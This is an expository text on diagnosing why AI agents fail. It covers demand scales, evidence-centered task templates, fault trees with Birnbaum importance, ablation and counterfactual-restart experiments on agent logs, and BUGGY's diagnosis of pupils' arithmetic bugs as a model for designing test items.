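Suppose results from many agents show that each ordinary step in a practice network adds 1 to its difficulty, and carrying a password adds 2. An agent with an ability of 2 should enter a one-step network 73% of the time. If it must also carry a password, the difficulty rises to 3 and the chance falls to 27%. With one step and two passwords, the difficulty is 5 and the chance is about 5%. You can calculate these chances before any agent has tried the network.

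Researchers can also use Fischer's model to detect when their list of operations is inadequate. They can estimate each item's difficulty directly and compare it with the model's sum. If networks with two passwords are much harder than the sum implies, the agent may be mixing up the passwords, and the model would need a term for that.

However, the model represents each agent's ability with a single number. A network with three ordinary steps also has a difficulty of 3, so under the model the agent should do equally well on that network and on the one-step network with a password. The engineer suspects that this agent is fine at long chains of steps but bad at passwords, and a single number can't represent that difference.

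### Eighteen kinds of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) names Fischer's model as an inspiration, but gives each system a separate ability for each kind of demand. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2, and its surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for this.

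The full scheme has 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A rubric describes each level with three examples. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

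Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. To check the ratings, they had five people rate a sample and discuss their differences. The average correlation between the group's consensus and GPT-4o's ratings was 0.86. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the items.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only items on which no other demand was higher, and found the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B's level was 4.3, and it got 62% of those items right. If somebody repeated the level-5 items 500 times, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. A benchmark builder can therefore lower a system's score by adding hard items without learning anything new about the system.

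Next, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which items each model would get right. For each model, they trained a simple program to do this from the item's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer was to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

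On new items of familiar kinds, the average was 0.84. It fell to 0.81 when they held back whole tasks and to 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of items, but only 0.79 on new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

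These are good results for so few numbers, but Zhou and colleagues also call the resulting explanations causal, which seems too strong. Many demands rise together across the items in existing benchmarks. For example, items that call for abstraction also tend to call for critical thinking and logic, so a system that fails them may lack any of the three. Separating them requires items that are high on one demand and low on the others, which random samples from existing benchmarks rarely contain.

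The ratings are already useful for checking what a benchmark tests. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other scale, so a wrong answer is poor evidence of bad logic. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to show much about the limits of a system's ability.

You can learn something similar from a much smaller model. *KLEAR* (2026) rates 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks on two scales: how much knowledge a question requires, and how hard it is to apply that knowledge to the case described. For 61.1% of the questions, the fact or rule is itself the answer, so a system that gets one wrong probably didn't know that fact or rule. Someone building a test of how well a system applies the law to a client's situation would have to look for questions in the other 38.9%.

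Other researchers have found the scales harder to use for demands that are always present. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), all 19,535 items require some language ability, but 97% require it only at the two lowest levels. Systems with fair language skills and systems with superb ones will both meet such demands, so the results may not distinguish them.

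It is also unclear whether the step from level 2 to level 3 in logic is as large as the same step in chemistry. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes basing the levels on the estimated share of the world's population that could answer an item correctly. On a scale with base 10, one person in ten could solve a level-1 item and one in a hundred a level-2 item. That would make the levels comparable between subjects, but the method relies on a language model to estimate how billions of people would do from the results of the few who took the test.

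### Templates for tasks

Ratings of finished items don't help much with writing new ones. Starting in the late 1990s, Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed a method for writing new items, called evidence-centered design, at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization. Test designers first decide what they want to be able to claim about a student. They then work out what the student would have to do to support that claim, and what kind of situation would give the student a chance to do it.

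They write this down as three linked models. The student model lists the abilities in question, and the evidence model sets out how to score a student's work and what the scores imply about those abilities. Their "task model", a narrower term than usual, is a template for a family of tasks, with some features that every task must have and others that task writers can vary.

For the password networks, the template might look like this:

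| Part of the template | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed features | The password is on one machine and works only on another |
| Variable features | The number of steps between finding the password and needing it, the number of useless files nearby, the length of the password |
| What the agent must leave behind | A full log of its commands |
| What to score | Whether it opened the file with the password, whether it tried the password on the second machine, whether it got in |

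If the agent never opens the file, the engineer can't learn from its failure whether it can carry a password to the second machine. If it opens the file but types only half the password into the second machine, the engineer should look at the harness. A benchmark that records only whether the agent got into the second machine would count both as the same failure.

Mislevy and colleagues did something close to this with Cisco, the maker of networking equipment. They designed a test in which students repaired faulty computer networks, and used the logs of the students' commands as evidence of how the students approached the repairs.

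Distinguishing fixed from variable features helps writers avoid accidentally changing what a task tests. Suppose a writer makes a network harder by encrypting the password. The agent now has to break the encryption first, so a failure may have nothing to do with carrying information forward. With a template, the writer has to decide whether encryption belongs in this family of tasks or another. Each variable feature could also be a term in Fischer's sum, which would let researchers measure how much difficulty it adds.

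Yu Lu Liu, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues adapted the method for AI in *ECBD* (2024). In their version, benchmark builders describe and justify each decision, including which capability they want to measure and how a system's responses count as evidence of it. The researchers applied it to three well-known language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found common design and documentation practices that could undermine the conclusions people draw from the scores.

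The method takes a lot of work, and even a careful template can be wrong. The designers may believe that the number of steps before the agent needs the password matters a great deal, then find that it makes no difference. But writing the template at least makes them state that belief so that somebody can test it.

### How much detail is enough?

Minton and colleagues thought their equation described a problem too crudely to show more than the direction of each effect. So they built a fuller model, in which they calculated how many conflicts correct and wrong values would have in a particular type of problem. With it they could estimate the chances that a repair moves the program closer to the solution or further away.

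For sparse graphs with 90 points, a repair was more likely to make things worse, which helps to explain why the program so often got stuck. For dense graphs, a repair was much more likely to make things better. To check this, they created problems with known solutions, gave some of the variables wrong values and measured what the rule did from 200 starting positions for each value of d. The results matched the predictions closely, so the extra detail was worth having for graphs. For the queens puzzle, they could still predict only the direction of the effect, because they had to simplify the pattern of conflicts and the puzzle has many solutions.

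More detail doesn't always improve predictions. Zhou and colleagues could predict success about as well with six of their scales as with the full set. A diagnostic benchmark may still need more than six. If long tasks in the benchmarks usually involve carrying information as well, a single scale for length will predict failures from either cause. But the engineer would respond to the two causes differently, perhaps by giving the agent more time in one case and a notebook in the other.

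A sensible test of a model of a task is whether it separates explanations that would lead you to act differently. The engineer needs to distinguish an agent that never found the password from one that found it and lost it, but doesn't need a theory of how language models represent passwords.

### Wrong models and other routes

Even a model that fits most problems can be badly wrong about a few. The min-conflicts equation treats all constraints alike. Minton and colleagues give the example of a student's four-year timetable that satisfies nearly every constraint but includes a first-year course that isn't offered that year. If later courses depend on that one, the student may have to rearrange most of the timetable, even though the small number of conflicts suggests it is nearly finished.

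Hubble's schedulers got around this by changing the problem to suit the rule. If observation A must come before B, and B before C, their program also recorded that A must come before C. A misplaced observation then violated several constraints instead of one, so the rule was more likely to detect it. This is much like Cohen's advice to change the system when it doesn't satisfy a good model's assumptions.

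A model can also leave out something that matters in practice. The equation describes the chance of a mistake but ignores the time it takes to count conflicts. In *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair*, Zweben, Davis and colleagues (1992) studied scheduling for Space Shuttle ground preparation. They found that some knowledge of the constraints made repairs much more effective, but that min-conflicts lookahead could make their scheduler perform worse overall.

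The hardest case is a system that does the task in a way the model's author never considered. The queens puzzle had a reputation for being hard, and it was hard for ordinary backtracking programs. With 1,000 queens and a limit of 100,000 moves, a standard backtracking program finished in 13% of runs. The newer min-conflicts program solved the puzzle for a million queens in under four minutes. An estimate of the puzzle's difficulty based on backtracking programs would have been far too high for min-conflicts.

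Language models raise the same problem, because people usually describe a task's demands by thinking about how a person would do it. A model that saw a question during training may have memorized the answer, even if a person would need careful reasoning to find it. Zhou and colleagues included the scale for unusual items partly to account for memorization, and the figure for guessing accounts for another shortcut. They left out some familiar human abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, because these aren't very informative about machines.

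They don't treat human judgment as the final authority on the scales either. They think further support for a scale has to come from whether it helps predict what systems do. That is reasonable for prediction, but the same items might be hard for a system and for people for entirely different reasons, and an engineer who trusted the human explanation would repair the wrong thing.

One way to catch this is to vary the supposed demand and see whether performance changes. Suppose the engineer increases the number of steps between finding the password and using it from one to ten, and the agent does just as well. The agent may be carrying the password perfectly, or it may be going back to the first machine and reading the file again each time. The engineer can check the log to see which. If the agent is rereading the file, it will fail on a network where it can't go back.

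## How does a task model show which parts of a system are critical?

An engineer can sometimes find the critical part of a system before testing anything, by listing the parts that must work for the task to succeed, estimating how reliable each one is, and calculating how much improving each one would help the whole system. Experiments then show whether the calculation was right, and with AI agents they often show that it was too simple.

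### Working it out on paper

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the failure of a whole system and branches down to the smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it in the early 1960s while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The branches join at gates, which show whether any one of the smaller failures is enough to cause the larger one (an OR gate) or whether they must all happen together (an AND gate).

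Suppose a customer-service agent handles a request by retrieving the customer's records, planning what to do and executing the plan. The request fails if any of these steps fails, so the fault tree is one OR gate with three failures beneath it.

A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together make the task fail, but wouldn't if any one of them were removed. This agent has three minimal cut sets, each with one failure: retrieval, planning or execution.

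Unlike the cut sets, a measure that the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in the late 1960s shows which part matters most. The Birnbaum importance of a part is the chance that the whole system succeeds when the part works, minus the chance that it succeeds when the part fails. It also gives the effect of a small improvement. If a part has an importance of 0.5, making it one percentage point more reliable makes the whole system half a percentage point more reliable.

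Suppose an agent's retrieval works 95% of the time, its planning 70% and its execution 90%, and the steps fail independently. The agent then completes 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.60 of its requests. If planning always worked, it would complete 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86 of them, and if planning always failed, it would complete none. The difference, 0.86, is the importance of planning. The same calculation gives 0.63 for retrieval and 0.67 for execution, so planning is the critical element.

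Planning's importance doesn't depend on its own 70%, so a part that hardly ever fails can still be important. If the agent also needs a login server that works 99.9% of the time, the server has an importance of 0.60, because nothing works without it. Making the server more reliable would help little, but it would be sensible to test what the agent does when the server is down.

### Adding a second planner

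Suppose the engineer adds a second planner that is as good as the first, and the agent can recognize a good plan if either planner produces one. The two planners now sit under an AND gate. If they fail independently, they both fail on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of requests, so planning works 91% of the time. The agent then completes 0.95 × 0.91 × 0.90 ≈ 78% of its requests.

| Part | Reliability | Importance with one planner | Importance with two planners |
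|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| First planner | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Second planner | 0.70 | | 0.26 |
| Execution | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Neither planner matters much any more, because when one fails the other usually succeeds. Execution is now the most critical part. A diagnostic benchmark full of awkward planning problems would have suited the first version of the agent, but for the second version its builder should put more effort into execution.

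But the planners may not fail independently. Suppose both misread any request that involves two orders, and 20% of requests do. Each planner also fails independently on 12.5% of the remaining requests, so its overall failure rate is still 30%. Both now fail on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.21 of requests, and the agent completes only 0.67. The shared weakness is a minimal cut set by itself, and its importance is 0.84, compared with 0.75 for execution. If the planners always failed on the same requests, the second one would add nothing and the agent would again complete only 0.60.

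To discover this, you would have to give both planners the same requests and count how often they fail together. Testing each planner separately wouldn't be enough, because each scores 70% either way.

Two planners are likely to share weaknesses when both are calls to the same language model or to closely related ones. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to find the first mistake in each of 57 runs by failing agents. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 runs, while GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 agreed on only 21.

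The calculation can also show that no part is critical. An agent that must get 50 steps right, each with a reliability of 0.99, completes 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of its tasks, about the same as the agent with one planner. But every step is equally important, and making one perfect would raise the success rate by less than a percentage point.

### Testing parts and wholes

The calculation needs a reliability figure for each part, and roboticists have long collected such figures. France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, has carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems since 2008. Its robot tests come in two kinds, as Avrin explains in *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*. A functionality benchmark tests one ability that isn't useful by itself, such as working out where the robot is. A task benchmark tests something useful, such as finding and fetching an object, and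 lets the robot use any method.

A robot's score on the fetching task doesn't show which component caused its failures. Good scores on all the components don't guarantee that the robot can fetch anything, because the components also have to work together. Avrin therefore recommends combining tests of the whole task with tests of individual components.

You can check a fault tree by comparing the whole system's success rate with the success rates of its steps. Suppose the customer-service agent's steps succeed 95%, 70% and 90% of the time when tested separately. The agent should then complete between 55% of its requests, if the failures never coincide, and 70%, if they coincide as much as possible. If it completes only 45%, those three failure rates can't fully explain the result. The planner may be writing plans in a form that the next step misreads, in which case the tree needs another branch.

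*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) also measured language-model agents stage by stage. GPT-4o was the best of the models at operating websites, with an overall score of 48.78%. The paper traced the main losses to a stage near the beginning, where the agent predicts what action it needs, and one at the end, where it selects an action on the page. The other models lost points at much the same stages.

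### Experiments on a system's parts

The simplest experiment is to change one thing and hold everything else constant. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an example by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, who took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as if they came from a user or a tool. Models then became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly. Since the words were identical, their difficulty can't explain the change.

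To catch interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, researchers can run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors they care about. Suppose the engineer with the password problem gives the agent a notebook, and crosses this with how soon it needs the password. These are invented results:

| | No notebook | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Password needed at once | 80% | 80% |
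| Password needed ten steps later | 30% | 75% |

If the engineer tried the notebook only on the easy networks, the notebook would seem useless. Its average effect across all the networks is 22.5 points, which doesn't describe its effect on either kind. The full table suggests that the agent forgets passwords over long stretches and that a notebook mostly prevents this.

With many factors, there are too many combinations to run, so researchers often test a carefully chosen fraction of them. This saves a lot of time but makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. A task model can help researchers decide which interactions they don't need to distinguish.

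Researchers can also swap one part for another. *OptiRepair* (2026) describes a system that repairs faulty supply-chain models in two phases, using a specially trained language model for each. When the researchers replaced the phase 1 model with a general-purpose one, the final score fell by 22 to 40 points. It fell by only 9 to 13 points when they replaced the phase 2 model.

That doesn't by itself show that phase 1 is more critical, because the replacement may have been worse at phase 1 than at phase 2. With Claude Opus 4.5 in place of the trained Qwen model, phase 1 success fell from 97.2% to 55.6%. We can also use these figures to test the simplest fault tree, in which both phases must succeed. The original system finished 81.7 / 97.2 = 84% of the problems that it got through phase 1. At that rate, the weakened system should finish 0.84 × 55.6 = 46.7% of all problems, and it finished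 45.1%. The same calculation comes within about three points for the other three phase 1 replacements, so multiplying the two success rates works well for this system.

Researchers can also test a step by replacing its output with a correct one, rather than by making the step worse. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) does this with technical questions about Hitachi software. To answer one, a model must recall the relevant facts, reason from them to a conclusion and write the answer. The researchers compare the model's score without help, with the correct facts in the prompt, and with the correct conclusions in the prompt. If the score jumps when they supply the facts, the model was failing to recall them. If it jumps only when they supply the conclusions, the model was failing to reason from the facts. Any errors that remain with the correct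 conclusions in the prompt come from writing the answer.

### Three early experiments

Around 1990, a few AI researchers ran experiments of this kind on planners. Their systems were tiny by current standards, but the researchers had clear ideas about which part or condition mattered.

Pollack and Ringuette gave their Tileworld agent a filter, which let it ignore options that clashed with what it already intended to do. Filtering takes time, but it also saves the time the agent would have spent thinking about options it was going to reject anyway. Pollack and Ringuette varied how fast the world changed and measured how much time the filter took and saved. According to Cohen, the filter took more time than it saved at every speed, though the time saved rose relative to the time taken as the world changed faster.

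If Pollack and Ringuette had tested only one speed, they might have discarded the filter. Instead they suspected that the filter would become much more valuable if the agent had a slower, more accurate way of thinking, because each skipped decision would then save more time. They could test this predicted interaction by varying both how long the agent takes to think and how fast the world changes.

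Researchers can also remove something from the task instead of the system. PRODIGY/EBL exploited nonrecursive structure, but it had no separate component for doing so that Oren Etzioni could switch off, so Etzioni removed the structure from the blocks world. The planner then performed worse, which was evidence that it needed the structure. A removal experiment can't show that the structure was enough, so Etzioni also needed the second program.

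Testing several conditions also helped researchers find a faulty assumption about the program's design in Phoenix, the firefighting simulator. The prediction about the best order for solving problems failed in only one of four conditions, so they might never have found the assumption if they had tested just one. In Cohen's view, rewriting the model to fit the program would only have been "formalizing a bad design".

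Phoenix also shows how hard it can be to decide what a part is worth. Adele Howe added a component that repaired failed plans, and tried several methods of repair. As Cohen explains in *The Dependent Variable* (1995), a good repair should be quick and should keep the plan going for a long time before it fails again. But a plan can run for a long time without achieving much, and then it would be better if it failed early. When a repaired plan did fail early, nobody could tell whether it would have made progress. The researchers could easily have compared the methods by how long the repaired plans ran, but they might have chosen the wrong method.

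### Reading the log

AI agents produce long logs, and one way to find the part that failed is to read the log and look for the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failures from teams of cooperating agents. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

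The experts spent a total of about 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automatic methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. In *ReCast* (2026), three newer models that read the logs one step at a time still found the marked step in only 11% to 32% of cases, on the same dataset and a similar one.

Scores on some other tests are far higher, but often for bad reasons. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that simply naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. They also studied 596 failures of customer-service agents. Most of these agents had given up while the goal was still within reach, so no step had ruined the run, and the labelling rule marked the step where the agent gave up. Naming the last step did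 little better than chance on the only 66 failures that contained an action that demonstrably put the goal out of reach.

Planting errors gives researchers a known answer, but it also creates other clues to where the errors are. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined runs of a text-game agent in which other researchers had planted one error per run. The agent's written reasoning happened to stop right after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which didn't use this shortcut, found 58.8% of the errors.

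Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added some relevant reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The best of them would be a poor choice for diagnosing a real failure. In another benchmark, a program that used only the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. The planted and natural errors came mostly from different subjects, which may explain part of the gap.

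Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that somebody who only reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. For example, an agent may misspell a filename at step 5, correct it at step 6 and fail at step 40 for an unrelated reason. To find out whether step 5 mattered, you have to change it and run the agent again.

### Restarting from the middle

Shen and colleagues did this with an agent that repairs bugs in real software. They took 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes completed. For each run, they rebuilt the agent's workspace as it was after many of the steps, let the agent continue several times from each one, and counted how often it succeeded. This took about 331 continuations per failed run. The chance of success starts at the agent's usual rate for the task and ends at zero, and the steps where it drops are where the run goes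 wrong.

In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did. The largest drop in success rate usually came early, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The agent would read something, form the wrong idea about the bug and act on it later.

The researchers also asked four language models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step where the agent's chance of success fell the most. For 66% of the steps the models named, that chance didn't fall at all.

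The first of those figures reflects a harsher test than it seems to, because the experiment can't locate the largest drop very precisely. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. The second figure is more direct, but it also relies on as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, so the experiment probably missed some small drops. The better evidence against the models' answers comes from using them to decide where to restart a failing agent. Restarting at the steps chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the steps that the models named lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because some of the models also found "mistakes" in most of the successful runs.

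In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. These runs are more like the imaginary agent with 50 equally important steps than the one with a weak planner. A benchmark that attributes every failure to one decisive step will be wrong about failures that have no such step.

### Repairing one step

You can also test a diagnosis by using it to repair the run. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), 13 models each read the logs of 62 failures by agents doing office work for an imaginary online shop. For each failure, the model had to choose one step and replace the agent's action with a better one. The original agent then continued from that step five times. As a control, it also continued five times from the same step with its original action, since it might succeed on another attempt without the replacement.

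Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over this control, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Current models are therefore much better at suggesting a useful repair than their low scores for naming a step imply. The tests differ in many ways, but one reason for the gap is that a run can have several steps where a repair would work, and a dataset that marks only one step counts the others as wrong.

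A repair can work without fixing the original cause. In one run, an agent worked out a customer's refunds and then sent an incomplete email about them. Nine models replaced the email, and seven of those repairs succeeded every time, compared with one success in five for the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three out of five with the original refund. Correcting the email at the end is enough if you only want this customer to get the right one, but you would still need to know why the agent left something out to stop it from writing bad emails.

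Cut sets help explain what such tests can miss. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it turns failure into success. Suppose an agent makes two unrelated mistakes, either of which is enough to make the task fail. Each mistake is a minimal cut set, so correcting one leaves the other. If the agent repeats the second mistake whenever it reruns, neither step counts as responsible. If the task instead fails only when both mistakes happen, correcting either one prevents the failure, so both steps count as responsible.

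*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such combinations with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. You imagine correcting the mistakes in every possible order and average how much each correction adds. If two mistakes must both be corrected, the second correction gets all the credit in either order, so each mistake receives half on average. The researchers tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers, so it is hard to know how well it would work on real agents.

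Restarting an agent exactly where it stopped is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored it and continued. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the uninterrupted run in 9 of 24 cases at a low rate of tool failure and in 20 of 24 at a higher rate. The saved file didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the uninterrupted run.

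It also matters whether you restore the agent's surroundings or only what it remembers, because showing a coding agent a tidier history wouldn't repair code it had already damaged. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a clean copy, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work.

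### What if you can't separate the parts?

All these methods assume that a system has parts you can consider one at a time. Avrin could reasonably assume this about robots, because engineers build them from components with different jobs and have little reason to duplicate a function. A language model has no such components for planning or remembering. Its developers trained the whole network at once, and the same weights may do the planning, execution and checking.

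You can still treat the agent's steps as its parts, as Shen and colleagues did, or use its software's separate calls to a model. But these parts may depend on each other in awkward ways. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service agent that made four calls in a row to reword the request, make a plan, choose a tool and write the reply. They replaced each call's output with a much better one from a stronger model and reran the rest. Overall failure, as scored by another language model, fell most when they replaced the choice of tool.

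So they tried to improve the choice of tool by adding five examples of corrected mistakes to that step's prompt. The agent got worse with two of the three models they tested and hardly changed with the third. Adding corrections to the first step, which had mattered least in the diagnosis, gave better results with all three models. The improvement over the original agent was too small to be certain of, but for two of the models, correcting the first step was clearly better than correcting the choice of tool.

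Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, so changing those errors disrupts the later steps. They found signs of this adaptation in the two models that got worse but not in the third, which is weak evidence with only three models. The examples might instead have made the agent worse at choosing tools. When Yoon and Kim supplied the correct tool choice directly, performance improved greatly in both models they tried.

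Their result is consistent with the idea of a critical element, since the choice of tool clearly had a large effect on the outcome. But Birnbaum importance measures the gain from making a part more reliable, and an engineer who edits a prompt can't be sure the edit made it more reliable. The usual analysis also assumes that a working part never does harm, which isn't always true of agents. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 10,000 runs in which giving an agent a badly specified plan did more damage than giving it no plan.

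If the parts interact this strongly, the engineer can test the planner and the step that follows it as a pair. This gives a less detailed diagnosis, but the engineer can check it by repairing the pair and running the whole task again on requests not used in the diagnosis.

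## How is a task model turned into test items?

An engineer who suspects a particular cause of failure needs test items that could show the suspicion is wrong. Demand scales help estimate how likely a system is to fail an item, but they don't help predict which wrong answer it will give, and that answer is often more informative than the fact that it failed.

You can write such items in five steps:

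1. State the suspected cause precisely enough that somebody else could act it out.
2. Work out the wrong answer it would produce on a possible item.
3. Change the item until rival causes would produce different answers.
4. Add a control item, which matches the first except for the feature under study.
5. Compare the whole pattern of answers with what each cause predicts.

Education researchers worked in much this way in the 1970s, using arithmetic, where it is easy to check every step on paper.

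### Two pupils who can't subtract

Pupil A always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. Pupil B borrows ten when the top digit is too small, but forgets to reduce the next column by one.

Suppose a teacher asks two pupils for 52 − 17. Pupil A works out 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Pupil B works out 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Both write 45 instead of 35, so the teacher can see that they have gone wrong but not that they need different help.

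Changing one digit makes the two pupils give different answers. On 53 − 17, where the correct answer is 36, Pupil A writes 44 and Pupil B writes 46.

If the bottom digit is larger than the top one by d, Pupil A writes d and Pupil B writes 10 − d. These answers are the same only when d is 5. Of the 45 pairs of digits with the larger one at the bottom, five differ by 5, so a teacher who chose among the 45 at random would pick a pair that can't distinguish the two pupils about one time in nine.

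A good control item is 57 − 13, which uses the same four digits but needs no borrowing. Both pupils should get it right. If one of them doesn't, that pupil probably has a problem other than borrowing, or in addition to it.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list dozens of these systematic errors, which they call bugs. Here are the answers that four of them produce:

| What the pupil does | 52 − 17 | 53 − 17 | 57 − 13 |
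|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 35 | 36 | 44 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger (Pupil A) | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| Borrows but doesn't reduce the next column (Pupil B) | 45 | 46 | 44 |
| Reduces the next column, then takes the smaller digit from the larger | 35 | 34 | 44 |
| Changes the top digit to 10 instead of adding 10 to it | 33 | 33 | 44 |

The item 52 − 17 is even worse than it first seemed, because the pupil in the fourth row gets it right by a faulty method. On 53 − 17, each of the five pupils gives a different answer.

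Answering 44 once doesn't prove that a pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger, because pupils also make slips, where they do something they didn't intend. Brown and VanLehn therefore didn't accept that a bug existed until it had reproduced every digit of somebody's answers on a test.

Predicting a pupil's exact answers is a demanding standard. A pupil who chose two digits at random would match a two-digit prediction once in a hundred times, and three such predictions in a row once in a million. Predicting only that the pupil will get three items wrong is a much weaker test, since any pupil who is bad at subtraction might do that.

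### BUGGY

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a program called BUGGY around this idea. Their well-known paper on it appeared in 1978, but *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) had already described how it worked. The researchers divided arithmetic into small procedures, such as borrowing or finding the difference in one column. They wrote a correct version of each procedure and added, on average, two or three faulty ones.

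When a faulty version is switched in, the program produces the answer that a pupil with that misunderstanding would write. The researchers' examples include more than twenty different answers to 15300 − 9522, for which the correct answer is 5778. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger would write 14222. To diagnose a real pupil, the program tries the faults one at a time and in combination on the same problems, then keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers.

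Brown and colleagues give an example of a teacher who guesses wrongly why a pupil made a mistake. The pupil, Max, works out 437 − 284 and writes 253. The teacher tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 when he borrowed. But Max never borrowed. He took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he has no idea what the teacher means and concludes that he must be stupid.

The middle column of Max's problem has a 3 above an 8. The two errors give the same answer because 8 − 3 and 13 − 8 are both 5. If the teacher had asked for 447 − 284, Max would have written 243, while a pupil who borrowed but forgot to reduce the next column would have written 263.

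Another pupil's errors seemed random to his teacher for much of a school year. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the other. In one word problem, he correctly saw that he had to add 2975 and 1828, then wrote 3191. He got the final 1 from 5 + 8 = 13, and the other 1 from 9 + 8 = 17. The teacher saw only the final answer and thought the pupil had trouble with word problems too.

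### Items that can only agree with you

BUGGY was also a game for student teachers. The program simulated a pupil with a hidden bug, and the players gave it problems until they thought they had found the bug. The program then asked them to predict the pupil's answers to five new problems. It tried to choose three that the bug would affect and two that it wouldn't, so the players also had to know when the pupil would be right.

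One team began with a pupil's answer of 13 to 17 + 5. They then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and the pupil answered 15 and 23. They decided that when a column came to more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of the total. In 17 + 5, 7 + 5 makes 12, and 1 + 2 makes 3, the last digit of the pupil's answer.

The team's theory fit all three answers, but it was wrong. The pupil was adding up every digit in the problem, regardless of columns. The team found this out only when the program gave them 21 + 39. Their theory predicted 51, but the pupil answered 15. They then tried problems with longer numbers, such as 51 + 1707, which the pupil answered with 21, and soon found the real bug.

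The team's first problems were so similar to the original example that they could hardly have exposed the mistake. Brown and colleagues recommend always having at least two hypotheses and choosing problems for which those hypotheses predict different results. Benchmark builders can easily choose their tests too narrowly as well. If they suspect that an agent fails because tasks are long, and test it only on long tasks, every failure will seem to support that explanation.

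The researchers tested 24 student teachers before and after about 90 minutes with the game. Given sets of wrong answers that followed a pattern, the student teachers correctly explained 55 of 168 before playing and 75 afterwards. No comparison group took both tests without playing, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Even afterwards, they explained fewer than half of the patterns, which suggests that relying on people to find the cause by looking through wrong answers is risky.

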